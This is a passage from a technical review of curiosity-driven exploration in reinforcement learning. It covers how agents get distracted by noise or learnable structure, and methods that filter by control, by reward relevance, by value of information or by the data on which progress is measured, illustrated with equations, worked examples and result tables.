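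Both results measure surprise rather than importance. A pattern in one shop's sales may surprise an economist and still be of no use to them. To detect capture by unimportant findings, researchers would need to ask the experts a separate question, such as whether a finding would change what they study or advise. If the most surprising findings scored no better on this question than findings from a random search, the system would be finding surprising patterns that are no more important than those found by chance.

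A system rewarded for surprise is also rewarded for finding coincidences. Even if the 40 columns were unrelated, about 39 of the 780 pairs would pass the usual test for statistical significance, because about one in 20 unrelated pairs passes by chance. Such a coincidence usually won't recur in new data, but it is a permanent feature of this dataset, like the archive's record of old coin flips, so the system can find it again whenever it repeats the analysis. Checking each discovery on fresh data would remove most coincidences but would still let through patterns that are real and trivial.

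### Direct evidence of capture by structure

There is strong evidence that noise does harm. Several groups added random screens to different environments and saw agents explore less or score lower. The evidence that learnable structure does harm is much thinner. No agent rewarded for learning in these experiments did worse at a separate task because of something it could learn. Kim and colleagues used the closest reward to this, and their robot preferred complex, learnable objects, but it had no other task to neglect. Savinov and colleagues observed the most similar harm when their agents explored less while apparently staying near the walls, but those agents were rewarded for error.

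The arithmetic of the two-room building gives good reason to expect the effect, but its size in a realistic setting is unknown. Researchers could measure it by training the robot arm with a progress reward in front of five backgrounds: a blank wall, random pixels, a short loop of film, new footage in its original order, and the same new footage with the frames shuffled. If the reward filters out noise properly, random pixels should delay the arm only slightly compared with the blank wall. The loop should delay it until the model has memorised the film. The ordered and shuffled footage contain the same pictures, so comparing them would show how much of any further delay comes from motion that the model can learn to predict.

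## Filtering by what the agent can control

A robot in a street can learn about leaves, traffic and faces, but its actions have little effect on most of them. Several researchers have therefore proposed making an agent curious only about the parts of the world that its actions affect. This filter should exclude noise and also many learnable distractors, such as a film on a distant screen, which the robot could learn about but not change. The filter also needs no task reward, so designers can use it where task rewards are rare.

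### Predicting the agent's own action

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent that watches leaves in a breeze. The leaves hold its attention as a noisy TV would, although they make no difference to it. Pathak and colleagues considered learning progress as a remedy but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. Instead, they changed what the agent has to predict:

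1. An encoder (a neural network) turns each observation $s_t$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An inverse dynamics model takes the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder as well as the model to improve this prediction.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
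4. The agent's curiosity reward is the forward model's error:

$$r = \frac{\eta}{2} \, \lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. The position of a leaf does not help the inverse model to work out whether the agent turned left or right, so the encoder has no reason to represent it. The agent then earns nothing for failing to predict the leaf.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze whose goal was at least 270 steps away. When they covered 40% of the image with white noise, the agent still scored perfectly, while an agent that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. But a reward for learning should also be unaffected by white noise, so this test does not show whether the filter excludes learnable distractors.

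An encoder may represent information that its training task does not require. *Never Give Up*, an exploration method for video games, uses similar features. Its 2020 paper reports that these features still contained the number of the room the agent was in, although predicting the action did not require it. This extra information can influence the reward.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains the encoder to discard some distractors by using the errors of the forward and inverse models together, which favors features that reveal the action and are easy to predict. In one test, the agent controlled one dot on a white canvas while a second dot moved at random. The encoder left out the second dot, because representing it would have increased the forward model's error without helping to identify the action. This reasoning is weaker for a learnable distractor.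 If the second dot had moved in a regular circle, the forward model could have learned to predict it, so representing it would have added very little error.

### Why one step is not enough

An encoder trained to predict single actions can also discard information that the agent needs. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor of six squares, and the encoder labels them A, B, C, A, B, C. A change from A to B, B to C or C to A means that the agent moved right, and the reverse changes mean that it moved left. If the label stays A, the agent bumped into the left wall, and if it stays C, the agent bumped into the right wall. The labels are therefore enough to identify every action, but the agent cannot use them to tell the first square from the fourth.

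The problem appears over two steps. An agent that starts on the second square and ends on the first must have moved left and then bumped into the wall. If it ends on the fourth, it must have moved right first. The labels go from B to A in both cases, so the encoder must label the first and fourth squares differently to identify the first action.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, built a method on this idea, called AC-State. It trains an encoder $f$ to minimise

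$$-\log P\big(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k});\, k\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the next action, and $x_{t+k}$ is the observation $k$ steps later, with $k$ varying during training. The method also pushes the encoder to use as few labels as possible. Lamb and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the smallest encoder among those that predict best keeps everything the agent can control and everything that affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. It discards the rest. The proof assumes that:

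- the world divides into a part that the agent can affect and an exogenous part, and neither influences the other;
- the agent's part has a finite number of states, changes without randomness, and lets the agent get from any state to any other;
- the agent collects its data with actions that cover all of these states and do not depend on the exogenous part.

Yonathan Efroni and colleagues proved a similar guarantee earlier, but their algorithm had to start every episode from the same state. The condition that actions not depend on the distractor is awkward for a curious agent, because stopping to watch a distractor violates that condition. Lamb and colleagues meet it by using random actions, or plans that depend only on what the encoder keeps.

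In a test with a real robot arm, AC-State distinguished all nine of the arm's positions, while a one-step model merged three of them. AC-State also ignored a television, flashing lights and moving toys in the background. In a second test, which is more relevant to learnable distractors, the observation showed nine mazes, each with a separately controlled agent. A predictive model could have learned the layout of every maze, but an encoder trained on one agent's actions kept that agent's position and discarded the other mazes.

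*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a simple environment in which AC-State still merges states that the agent needs to tell apart. The agent could not predict from the resulting labels where a sequence of four moves would take it. The paper proposes adding a forward model that predicts the next label, which restores the guarantee.

### Progress in reaching goals

Another way to filter by control is to reward an agent for improving its skills instead of its predictions. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, gave a simulated robot arm four types of goal: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube across a table, lifting the cube to a point, and stacking it on another cube. The robot regularly tests itself, and its learning progress on a type of goal, $LP_i$, is the difference between its success rate over the last 300 tests and the 300 before. It then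 chooses which type to practise with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where $N$ is the number of types and $\varepsilon$, which Colas and colleagues set to 0.4, is the share of choices made at random. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the robot also returns to skills that it is losing.

Colas and colleagues then added distracting goals, which involved pushing cubes that were out of the robot's reach and moved at random. They compared the robot with one that chose its goals at random, using 0, 4 and 7 types of distracting goal. The distractors slowed learning of the four achievable types, and the advantage of CURIOUS over random choice grew as more distractors were added. The results are learning curves, but the formula gives an idea of the size of the advantage. The table shows how much of the robot's practice,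 excluding self-tests, goes to achievable goals if it measures no progress on the impossible ones.

| Distracting types | Random choice | CURIOUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 7 | 36% | 75% |

With seven distracting goal types, CURIOUS spent about twice as much practice on achievable goals, but all the distracting goals were impossible. If the robot could have reached seven toys unrelated to its job, it would have made progress with them, and the formula would have given them as much practice as useful goals with equal progress. The robot might even have returned to a useless skill whenever it began to forget it.

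Two related systems can steer an agent away from things it cannot control, but neither measures whether controlling an object is worthwhile. GRIMGEP groups possible goals into clusters and favours those where the agent's performance is changing. Control What You Can learns which objects an agent can move and which ones, such as tools, it must master before others.

### Four kinds of information

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) classifies information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning.) The paper's example is a person who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The table adds more examples and shows what a filter based only on control would do with each kind of information.

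| Kind of information | Examples | Filter's decision | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, affects the reward | The curtain | Keep | Yes |
| Controllable, does not affect the reward | A bird that the curtain scares away; a toy; a television with a remote control | Keep | No |
| Uncontrollable, affects the reward | The weather; a traffic light | Discard | Sometimes |
| Uncontrollable, does not affect the reward | A passing plane; leaves in a breeze | Discard | No |

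The filter works correctly in the first and last rows. In the second row it lets distractors through, and in the third it can discard information the agent needs.

### Controllable but useless

A television with a remote control passes the filter because the agent's own action changes the picture. The encoder has to represent enough of the picture to show whether the agent pressed the button. If the button brings up a random channel, as in Burda and colleagues' maze, the agent still receives a reward for prediction error despite the filter.

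The agents that wasted their ammunition in Savinov and colleagues' mazes used Pathak and colleagues' method. The agents controlled the shots and could see them clearly, but shooting did not help them reach the goal.

When the camera moves, the filter can also keep things that the agent cannot affect. A robot does not control the pattern of a carpet, but it can tell that it has moved left by comparing where the pattern appears in two successive images. The pattern therefore helps the inverse model, so the encoder may learn to represent parts of it. This might explain why Savinov and colleagues' agents apparently stayed near textured walls.

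The filter helps even less against distractors that the agent creates. Suppose a robot has a pen and can fill or leave blank each square of a 10 by 10 grid. It fully controls which of the $2^{100}$ possible drawings it makes. A reward for skill would fade once the robot could fill any square reliably, but the robot could then move on to a harder kind of drawing. An agent with an encryption device also controls when the device starts and which message it encrypts. In the language-model systems described earlier, the conjecturer writes every problem, so a filter for control would not separate useful problems from useless ones.

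### Empowerment and the alarm

Some rewards go further and pay an agent for having control, whether or not it is learning anything. The main example is empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent's next $n$ actions can have on a later observation:

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\; o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation after the last action, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the observation provides about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions. A remote control with eight buttons, one for each of eight channels, gives an agent 3 bits of empowerment over a single step. A button that jumps to a random channel out of 1,000 gives slightly less than 1 bit, because the agent controls only whether the picture changes. Empowerment therefore discounts randomness, but it is still high for a television that the agent can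 control.

Viteri and colleagues show what an agent can lose by maximising it. Their example is the earlier machine, whose alarm may ring once, at any time, or never. The agent's first action permanently chooses between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, it does not reveal this, but its display stays on and shows a digit that the agent chooses, in a random colour. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

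The display responds on every second step, and on those steps the agent controls one bit, the digit. If $s$ is the agent's probability of choosing inspection, its average empowerment is

$$\frac{1-s}{2}$$

bits per step. An agent that maximises this average never inspects. Viteri and colleagues prove that the same is true with any discount factor below 1, and for any number of actions $n$.

Inspection is the better choice for collecting evidence. The agent already knows the rule that governs the display, so after inspecting, it could simulate everything the display would have shown. An agent that chose to play cannot recover the missing answer this way, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent.

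The practical loss depends on what the agent believed at the start. Viteri and colleagues sometimes assume a one-half chance that the alarm never rings, with each later ringing time half as likely as the one before. Then, if the alarm stays silent through its first ten chances to ring, the probability that it never will rises to 99.9%. The agent that chose to play would have lost little except time. Their stricter standard requires evidence that works equally well for every possible ringing time, and by that standard the loss never shrinks.

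Pathak and colleagues' reward would not keep an agent at this display forever, because the agent can soon predict a digit that it chooses itself. But the reward would not encourage inspection either. Under the same starting beliefs, the machine's first output is equally likely to be any of four symbols in either mode, so it does not help the inverse model infer which mode the agent chose. Training therefore does not lead the encoder to represent this output, even though it is the only one that answers the question about the alarm.

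### Uncontrollable but important

Ignoring something uncontrollable is sometimes harmless even when it affects the reward. Wang and colleagues describe the conditions. Let $x$ be the part of the world that the agent keeps, and let $y$ be a part that changes by itself and has no effect on $x$. If the reward is a sum of two separate terms, the total is

$$\sum_t r_x(x_t) + \sum_t r_y(y_t)$$

The agent cannot change the second sum, so the policy that maximises the first also maximises the total. For example, if sunny weather adds the same amount to a shop's sales whichever window display is used, the manager can choose a display without forecasting the weather.

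A traffic light does not meet this condition. Suppose a driver gets 1 point for crossing on green, loses 10 for crossing on red, and gets nothing for waiting. The better action depends on the light, so these scores can't be written as one term for the car plus one term for the light. A driver who ignored the light would either lose points by crossing on red or miss a point by waiting on green. The wind is just as important to a sailor, as Wang and colleagues note.

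The curtain is safe for a slightly different reason. Sunlight in the room depends on the weather and the curtain together, but opening the curtain never lets in less light, so the best action is the same in all weather. If opening it also let heat escape, the best action could depend on the weather.

Pathak and colleagues recognised this problem and argue that a curious agent should model things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But their inverse model trains the encoder to represent the car only if this helps to identify the agent's last action, and an approaching car usually does not help until it hits something. Lamb and colleagues' method is better in this respect, because an obstacle changes where the agent's actions lead. But their method may omit a red light, which does not physically stop a car. It is guaranteed to keep enough information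 for the best policy only if the reward does not depend on the exogenous part of the world.

Recent methods still have this weakness. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses only the controllable part of its encoding for control. Its developers acknowledge that this works well for irrelevant backgrounds but would fail if, for example, something blocked the camera's view of the task. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their encoder may discard information that later tasks need, and consider this desirable. In one of their demonstrations, a triangle rotated at random, outside the agent's control, and the encoder kept its position but lost its orientation. That loss would be serious if a later task required the agent to report which way the triangle was pointing.

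The training data can change what the filter keeps. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that an encoder may keep an uncontrollable distractor if it is correlated with the agent's actions. This could occasionally help. In recordings of careful drivers, red lights predict braking, so the encoder may keep them. They would not predict braking in recordings of a car that brakes at random. But the encoder would also keep a useless roadside sign if drivers tended to brake near it, so correlation with actions is not a reliable guide to importance.

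### Keeping what affects the reward

The most direct fix is to filter by reward as well as control. Wang and colleagues train a model to explain both the observations and the reward, while penalising the amount of information in the part the agent uses for planning. Uncontrollable factors can be left out of this part only if they contribute a separate term to the reward.

The test used a simulated robot at a desk, beside a television that played ordinary videos. The robot had to press a button to turn the television picture green. The model kept the robot arm, the button and the greenness of the screen, and discarded the content of the videos, the camera shake and the flickering lights. In one comparison, a policy trained with this model scored 628 points, while policies trained with two rival models scored 519 and 436.

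Another test used three simulated control tasks with ordinary videos playing in the background. The table compares the average scores across these tasks for Wang and colleagues' model and Dreamer, a model trained to reconstruct the whole image.

| Model | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised MDP | 801 | 598 |
| Dreamer | 849 | 228 |

Dreamer did slightly better without the videos but lost almost three quarters of its score with them. The gap with videos was smaller under a second way of training the policy. This supports the earlier argument that a background video can use up a model's capacity. It is not evidence of captured curiosity, because these agents received the task reward and no reward for learning. The videos also mixed noise with structure.

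*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises the method for overlooking uncontrollable factors that might influence the reward. In principle, the method should not overlook a traffic light, because a model that put the light in the discarded part could not reproduce the driver's scores. A real network may still make this mistake, especially if red lights are rare in its data.

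Other systems keep the uncontrollable part but model it separately. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, 2023) uses inverse dynamics to separate the controllable changes, then also forecasts the uncontrollable ones so that a self-driving car can take other traffic into account. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's encoding into the same four kinds of information as Wang and colleagues do. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and only the two reward-relevant groups help predict the reward. On tasks without added distractors, it scored 14% higher than the original model. Changing the background mostly affected the groups that the model does not use to predict reward.

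A curious agent could use these four groups to ignore toys and still watch traffic lights. But the model learns which information is relevant by predicting rewards, and an agent that needs curiosity may not have received any. Before its first reward, the agent could only separate what it controls from what it doesn't. A designer could supply recordings of successful runs, but an agent with these recordings has less need to explore.

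## Filtering by what would change a decision

An agent that learns what is relevant by predicting rewards has to wait for its first reward. It can avoid this wait if its designer supplies the reward function, the rule that gives the reward for any outcome. A robot that has never found the exit of a building can then work out that knowing where the exit is would help it, and that knowing the pattern of the carpet would not. Several methods use the reward function in this way to direct curiosity towards facts that could change what the agent does.

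### The value of a fact

As Howard's 1966 example of the whale steak showed, the number of bits in a fact does not measure its importance. Decision analysts instead use the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before making it:

$$\text{VOI}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid z]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here $Z$ is the unknown fact, $z$ is one possible answer, and $u(a)$ is the payoff from action $a$. In the first term the agent learns the answer before choosing, and in the second it chooses without learning it. According to the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, information has no value if the decision would be the same whatever the answer. Its value is never negative and never exceeds that of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty.

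Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. One leads to the exit and gives a reward of 1, and the other leads nowhere and gives 0. If each door is equally likely to be the exit, the robot's expected reward is 0.5. One bit identifying the exit door would raise this to 1, so that bit is worth 0.5. The pattern on the carpet contains 10,000 bits unrelated to the doors. Learning all of them would leave the expected reward at 0.5, so they are worth nothing. If studying the carpet took time or battery power, the robot would be worse off for doing it.

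This calculation depends on the robot's beliefs. If people walking to the exit had worn a path in the carpet, a few bits of information about the carpet would be valuable, but only a robot that considered this possible would look for them.

The value of information can also be too strict a filter. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that the exit is on the left, and it can read two signs, each of which is independently correct 80% of the time. If one sign points right, the robot is still 69% sure of the left door and chooses it anyway. One sign alone therefore has no value for the decision, although it provides about 0.1 bits about the exit. But if both signs point right, the probability of the left door falls to 36% and the robot should choose the right door. Reading both signs raises its expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.928, but a robot that judged one sign at a time would never read either. Information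 gain about the exit's location avoids this problem because it is positive even for the first sign.

### Learning targets

The learning target that Lu and colleagues propose combines the two ideas. The agent measures its progress in bits, but counts only bits about a chosen unknown, $\chi$. A good target meets two conditions:

- The agent needs only a modest number of bits about the environment to identify the target, written $\mathbb{I}(\chi;\mathcal{E})$.
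- An agent that knows the target can follow a policy with little regret (reward lost compared with the best policy).

In the doors example, the target is the position of the exit, which takes one bit to identify and leads to no regret.

Sometimes even identifying the best action takes more information than an agent can gather. Lu and colleagues simulated an agent with 5,000 slot machines, whose average payouts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gave it 1,000 plays. Identifying the best machine takes about 12.3 bits, and the agent could not try every machine even once. They therefore had it look for the first machine on the list whose average payout was within a set tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.05, about one machine in 20 qualifies, and identifying the first takes only about 5.7 bits. Averaged over 200 simulations, regret fell quickly as the tolerance increased from zero,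 then rose again when the agent began settling for poor machines.

An agent should usually remember more than its target. Suppose an agent wants to know which of two coins lands heads more often, and it stores only the probability that each coin is the one, currently 50%. It then flips the first coin and gets heads. If it had never flipped either coin before, the probability for the first coin should rise to 67%. If each coin had already landed heads 500 times and tails 500 times, it should rise only to about 51%. The agent cannot tell which update to make, because it stored the same 50% in both cases. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish the information an agent seeks from the information it retains.

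They also tested whether observations other than the reward are worth retaining. Each action produced a reward and several other signals that depended on the same unknown numbers. An agent that learned from the other signals needed much less time than one that learned from the reward alone, though doubling the number of signals did not halve the time. A filter that kept only rewards would have discarded these signals.

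### Information-directed sampling

A target tells an agent what to learn but not how much reward to sacrifice for it. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed an answer in 2014 called information-directed sampling. It uses the information ratio:

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\big(\text{expected regret at step } t\big)^2}{\text{expected information gain about } \chi \text{ at step } t}$$

A low ratio means that the agent pays little for each bit. At every step, the agent does the following:

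1. It uses its current beliefs to calculate the expected regret of each action.
2. It calculates how many bits each action should provide about the target.
3. It finds the probabilities of choosing each action that make the ratio as small as possible.
4. It draws an action using these probabilities, observes the result and updates its beliefs.

The calculation in the third step is easier than it looks, because some mixture of at most two actions always achieves the minimum.

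Suppose a room has eight levers. One gives 1 unit of reward whenever the agent pulls it, and the others give nothing. The room also has a map that shows which lever gives the reward, and an archive of 100 pages, each containing 100 bits unrelated to the levers. At each step, the agent can pull one lever, read the map or read one page.

| Action | Expected regret | Bits about the right lever | Bits about the whole room | Information ratio for the right lever |
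|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever | 0.875 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| Read the map | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Read a page of the archive | 1 | 0 | 100 | Infinite |

An agent that seeks information about the whole room reads the archive first. Information-directed sampling with the right lever as its target reads the map once and then pulls that lever forever, because its regret is now zero. It never opens the archive, since it would lose one unit of reward per page and learn nothing about the target.

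However, the ratio alone does not filter out the archive. If the designer chose the whole room as the target, each page would have a ratio of 0.01 and the map 0.33, so the agent would read all 100 pages before the map and lose 101 units of reward instead of 1.

Lu and colleagues prove a limit on total regret that makes the cost of a large target visible. If uncertainty about the target never increases on average, then over $T$ steps

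$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{I}(\chi;\mathcal{E}) \sum_{t} \Gamma_t} \;+\; \text{Regret}_\chi(T)$$

where $\text{Regret}_\chi(T)$ is the regret that would remain even if the agent knew the target from the start. In the room with the levers, this last term is zero for both targets. When the target is the right lever, the limit is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.33}$, or 1 unit, which is exactly what the agent loses. When the target is the whole room, the limit is about 115 units, slightly above the actual loss of 101.

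A simpler method, Thompson sampling, also avoids the archive. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. Reading a page is never the best way to earn reward, so the agent never does it. But the same is true of reading the map, so the agent has to find the right lever by trial and error, which takes an average of 3.5 failed attempts with eight levers and 63.5 with 128.

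Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on a similar problem with a single best option among 128. The agent could use probes instead of a map. Each probe tested half of the remaining options, so seven were enough to find the best one. No probe could be the best action, so Thompson sampling ignored them. Information-directed sampling used the probes and had far less regret. Its learning time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of options.

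The ratio is harder to use when information lies several steps away. If the map were in another room, the first step towards it would reduce the agent's reward and provide no bits, so its ratio would be infinite. The agent can count the information it expects over several steps, but then each choice depends on all the later ones. Lu and colleagues avoid this with an approximation in which the agent estimates how much it would learn about the target if it could discover the long-run reward of each action. They tested a version of this on a task in which the agent must make the right choice $N$ times in a row. An agent that explores at random needs more than $2^N$ attempts on average, or over a million when $N$ is 20. Both information-directed sampling and Thompson sampling avoided this exponential growth.

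### Letting the agent choose its target

Like Looks's weights, a fixed learning target requires the designer to know in advance what matters. Arumugam and Van Roy reduce this need by having the agent calculate the target. They use rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory about compressing data when some loss of accuracy is acceptable. A compressed photograph, for example, uses far fewer bits than the original and loses detail that few people would notice.

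In their version, the environment takes the place of the photograph and lost reward takes the place of lost detail. The agent looks for the target that needs the fewest bits about the environment while keeping the expected loss within a limit $D$:

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{p(\chi \mid \mathcal{E})} \mathbb{I}(\mathcal{E};\chi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(\mathcal{E},\chi)] \le D$$

Here $d(\mathcal{E},\chi)$ is the reward the agent loses by acting on target $\chi$ in environment $\mathcal{E}$. The designer can also set a price instead of a limit, in which case the agent minimises

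$$\mathbb{I}(\mathcal{E};\chi) + \kappa \, \mathbb{E}[d(\mathcal{E},\chi)]$$

The trade-off parameter $\kappa$ is the number of bits the agent is willing to learn to avoid losing one more unit of reward. If $\kappa$ is zero, the agent learns nothing, and as $\kappa$ increases the target approaches the best policy.

The agent can find the target with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It starts by making every possible target equally likely in every possible environment, then repeats two steps:

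1. It averages over the environments to find how often each target occurs overall, $q(\chi)$.
2. For each environment $e$, it makes each target's probability proportional to $q(\chi)\, 2^{-\kappa d(e,\chi)}$, so that targets which would lose a lot of reward there become unlikely.

The table applies this to the eight levers, with a loss of 1 for choosing a wrong lever.

| Trade-off parameter $\kappa$ | Chance of a wrong lever | Bits the agent has to learn |
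|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 0 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 4.4 | 25% | 1.49 |
| 6.0 | 10% | 2.25 |
| Very large | Near 0% | Nearly 3 |

Accepting a 10% chance of failure reduces the information the agent needs by a quarter. The archive does not affect any row, because two rooms that differ only in their archives have the same correct lever. Learning which archive is present would add bits without reducing the loss, so the agent excludes the archive without being told to.

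Simplifying the learning problem matters most when the agent can't feasibly learn the best policy. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of learning to play Go on a mobile phone, where a designer might accept much weaker play to make learning much easier.

The agent can recalculate its target as its beliefs change. In earlier work, the two researchers combined this calculation with Thompson sampling, which can miss informative actions like the map. They then replaced Thompson sampling with information-directed sampling and tested the result on bandit problems, in which an action affects only the immediate result. They report that one practical version of the combined method can find the best policy more efficiently than ordinary information-directed sampling. The designer still sets a single number to choose how much performance to give up for faster learning.

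### Information about the best trajectory

An agent's target can also be the output of a calculation. One example in *Pragmatic Curiosity*'s comparison of methods is Bayesian algorithm execution, which seeks information about what an algorithm would produce if it could run on the true environment. Viraj Mehta and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, using a planner as the algorithm. The planner's output is the optimal trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that earns the most reward.

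Let $\tau^*$ be the optimal trajectory, $x$ a situation and action the agent could try, and $y$ the result it would observe. After collecting data $D_t$, the agent tries the $x$ with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{H}(y \mid x, D_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\big[\mathbb{H}(y \mid x, D_t, \tau^*)\big]$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the optimal trajectory. To estimate the second term, the agent can draw several possible environments from its beliefs and plan the best trajectory in each. If a film of a busy street is playing behind a robot arm, knowing the arm's best movement would not make the next frame easier to predict. The two terms are then equal, so the agent gains nothing by watching.

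This method can also ignore parts of the environment that are closely related to the task. Suppose a robot has to cross a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only right or down and crossing as few rough squares as possible. Each square has a 5% chance of being rough. An agent that tries to learn the whole grid inspects all 100 squares, but each route crosses only 19. There is a 38% chance that the first route the robot inspects has no rough squares. No other route can be better, so the robot can then stop inspecting. If it does find a rough square, it can look for a detour without inspecting squares far from the route. On a grid with $n$ squares on each side, a route crosses $2n - 1$ of the $n^2$ squares, so the number of squares the robot could skip increases with the size of the grid.

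The robot needs some information about squares it will never cross. For example, it may have to learn that a shortcut is rough before it can confidently choose a longer route.

### Adjusting the weight on information

*Pragmatic Curiosity* adds information and regret together instead of dividing one by the other. The agent chooses the next query $x$ that maximises

$$\beta_t \, I\big(s; (x,y) \mid D_t\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(y)\big]$$

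where $s$ is the unknown that the designer considers relevant, $h(y)$ is an estimate of the regret from outcome $y$, and $\beta_t$ is the weight on information. A fixed weight is hard to choose in advance, as the lock and the archive showed, so the method recalculates it at each step from two quantities:

- The exchange rate compares the expected regret of the available queries with the information they provide. If a typical query costs 2 points of regret and provides 0.5 bits, the exchange rate is 4 points per bit.
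- The remaining uncertainty is a fraction that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the agent's uncertainty about $s$ approaches its minimum.

Leaving aside some technical limits, the weight is proportional to the product of the two. In this example, when half the uncertainty remains, the weight is 2 and a typical query earns a bonus of 1 point. If queries had by then become less informative, at 0.25 bits each, the exchange rate would rise to 8 points per bit and the weight to 4, leaving the bonus at 1 point. So the weight doesn't have to fall steadily, but a typical query's bonus shrinks as the agent resolves the relevant uncertainty.

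The developers tested the method on three simulated problems in which an agent used sensors to find pollution sources before deciding how to respond. They compared it with several alternatives, including a greedy agent that used only the value of information from the next measurement. The table gives the best constant weight for each problem and the result of adjusting it.

| Problem | Best constant weight | Result of adjusting the weight |
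|---|---|---|
| Find one source, starting with a misleading belief about where it is | 0.1 | Reduced expected losses fastest |
| Send a response team, with mistakes more costly in some areas | 0 | Among the best methods |
| Decide which suspected sources to repair | 5 | A strong constant weight did better |

A greedy agent that starts with a misleading belief has the same difficulty as the robot with two signs, because one measurement may not be enough to change its decision. A bonus for information helps it keep measuring. Across the three problems, adjusting the weight on this bonus reduced expected losses by up to 39% compared with the greedy agent. In the second problem the best weight was zero, so any general reward for information made the results worse.

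Adjusting the weight made the method easier to set up. With an adjusted weight, 44% of the settings tested came within 5% of the best result for the problem, compared with 20% with a constant weight.

Another test was a drug search where the goal was to find active molecules with as many different core structures as possible, so a second molecule with a structure already found was worth little. The method found 9.75 new groups of structures on average, compared with 2.00 for a greedy search. Information-directed sampling found more active molecules, but they belonged to fewer groups. Whether a molecule is a useful discovery or a distraction therefore depends on how the designer defines regret.

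### Computing cost and the size of the tests

These methods take a lot of computation because the agent has to reason about what it might learn before it learns it. Computing the information ratio exactly requires a probability for every environment the agent considers possible, and a room described by 10,000 unknown bits has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions. An agent can leave the archive out of the calculation if it knows the archive is unrelated to the levers, but in an unfamiliar place it may not know which parts are unrelated.

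Lu and colleagues use approximations to reduce the computation required. Their agent trains a group of neural networks instead of maintaining a full set of beliefs, and it treats disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. It also replaces information gain with a variance measure. Their comparisons with Thompson sampling used groups of 10 or 20 small networks on problems simplified to isolate each effect. They describe developing reliable approximations for larger problems as an active area of research. An earlier method inspired by information-directed sampling had improved scores in Atari games, but they think it did not make full use of the ability to seek information.

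The pollution tests in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, from 2026, are also small. The agent chose among 400 sensor locations and made eight measurements. In the first problem, it considered 1,600 possible combinations of location and strength and could update the probability of each one exactly, which a robot with a camera could not do. The drug search and a similar search for superconductors were closer to practical use, but in both, the designers had already defined which discoveries counted.

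There is also little direct evidence that these methods resist learnable distractors. Neither the 128-option problem nor the pollution tests included anything like the archive. In theory, an agent would ignore one, but the theory assumes accurate beliefs. An approximate agent could still be captured if its networks wrongly treated the archive as evidence about the levers. Adding a large, unrelated archive to the existing tests would be an easy way to check.

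### Dependence on the reward function and the prior

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent that filters information by whether it would change a decision depends on its designer's reward function to determine which facts matter. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot only for collecting dust, the robot would ignore the location of a fragile vase unless the vase got in its way.

The prior (the agent's starting beliefs) determines which facts appear connected. A robot whose prior rules out any link between the carpet and the exit will never look for a worn path. But if its prior allows everything to be connected, any page of the archive might contain a clue to the right lever, so the robot has some reason to keep reading until it learns that the pages do not help.

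A broad reward function can also make the distractors relevant again. If the robot may later have to answer questions about anything in the building, every page of the archive could change a decision, and a target that supports good answers must include almost all of the archive's information. Without a reward function, regret is undefined and these methods cannot rank one fact above another.

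## Filtering by the data on which progress is measured

A designer who cannot write a reward function may still be able to list questions that the agent should learn to answer. The agent can then study anything, but it earns reward only when its predictions on those questions improve. In the two-room building, the designer could list only questions about the lock's rule. Reading the archive would then earn no reward, so even an agent that looks only one visit ahead would start in the task room and learn the rule after 20 visits instead of 10,020.

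Much of the work on this kind of filter comes from active learning, in which a model selects the examples for a person to label. For instance, a company might have millions of photographs from the web, most of them irrelevant to the task, and enough money to label a few hundred.

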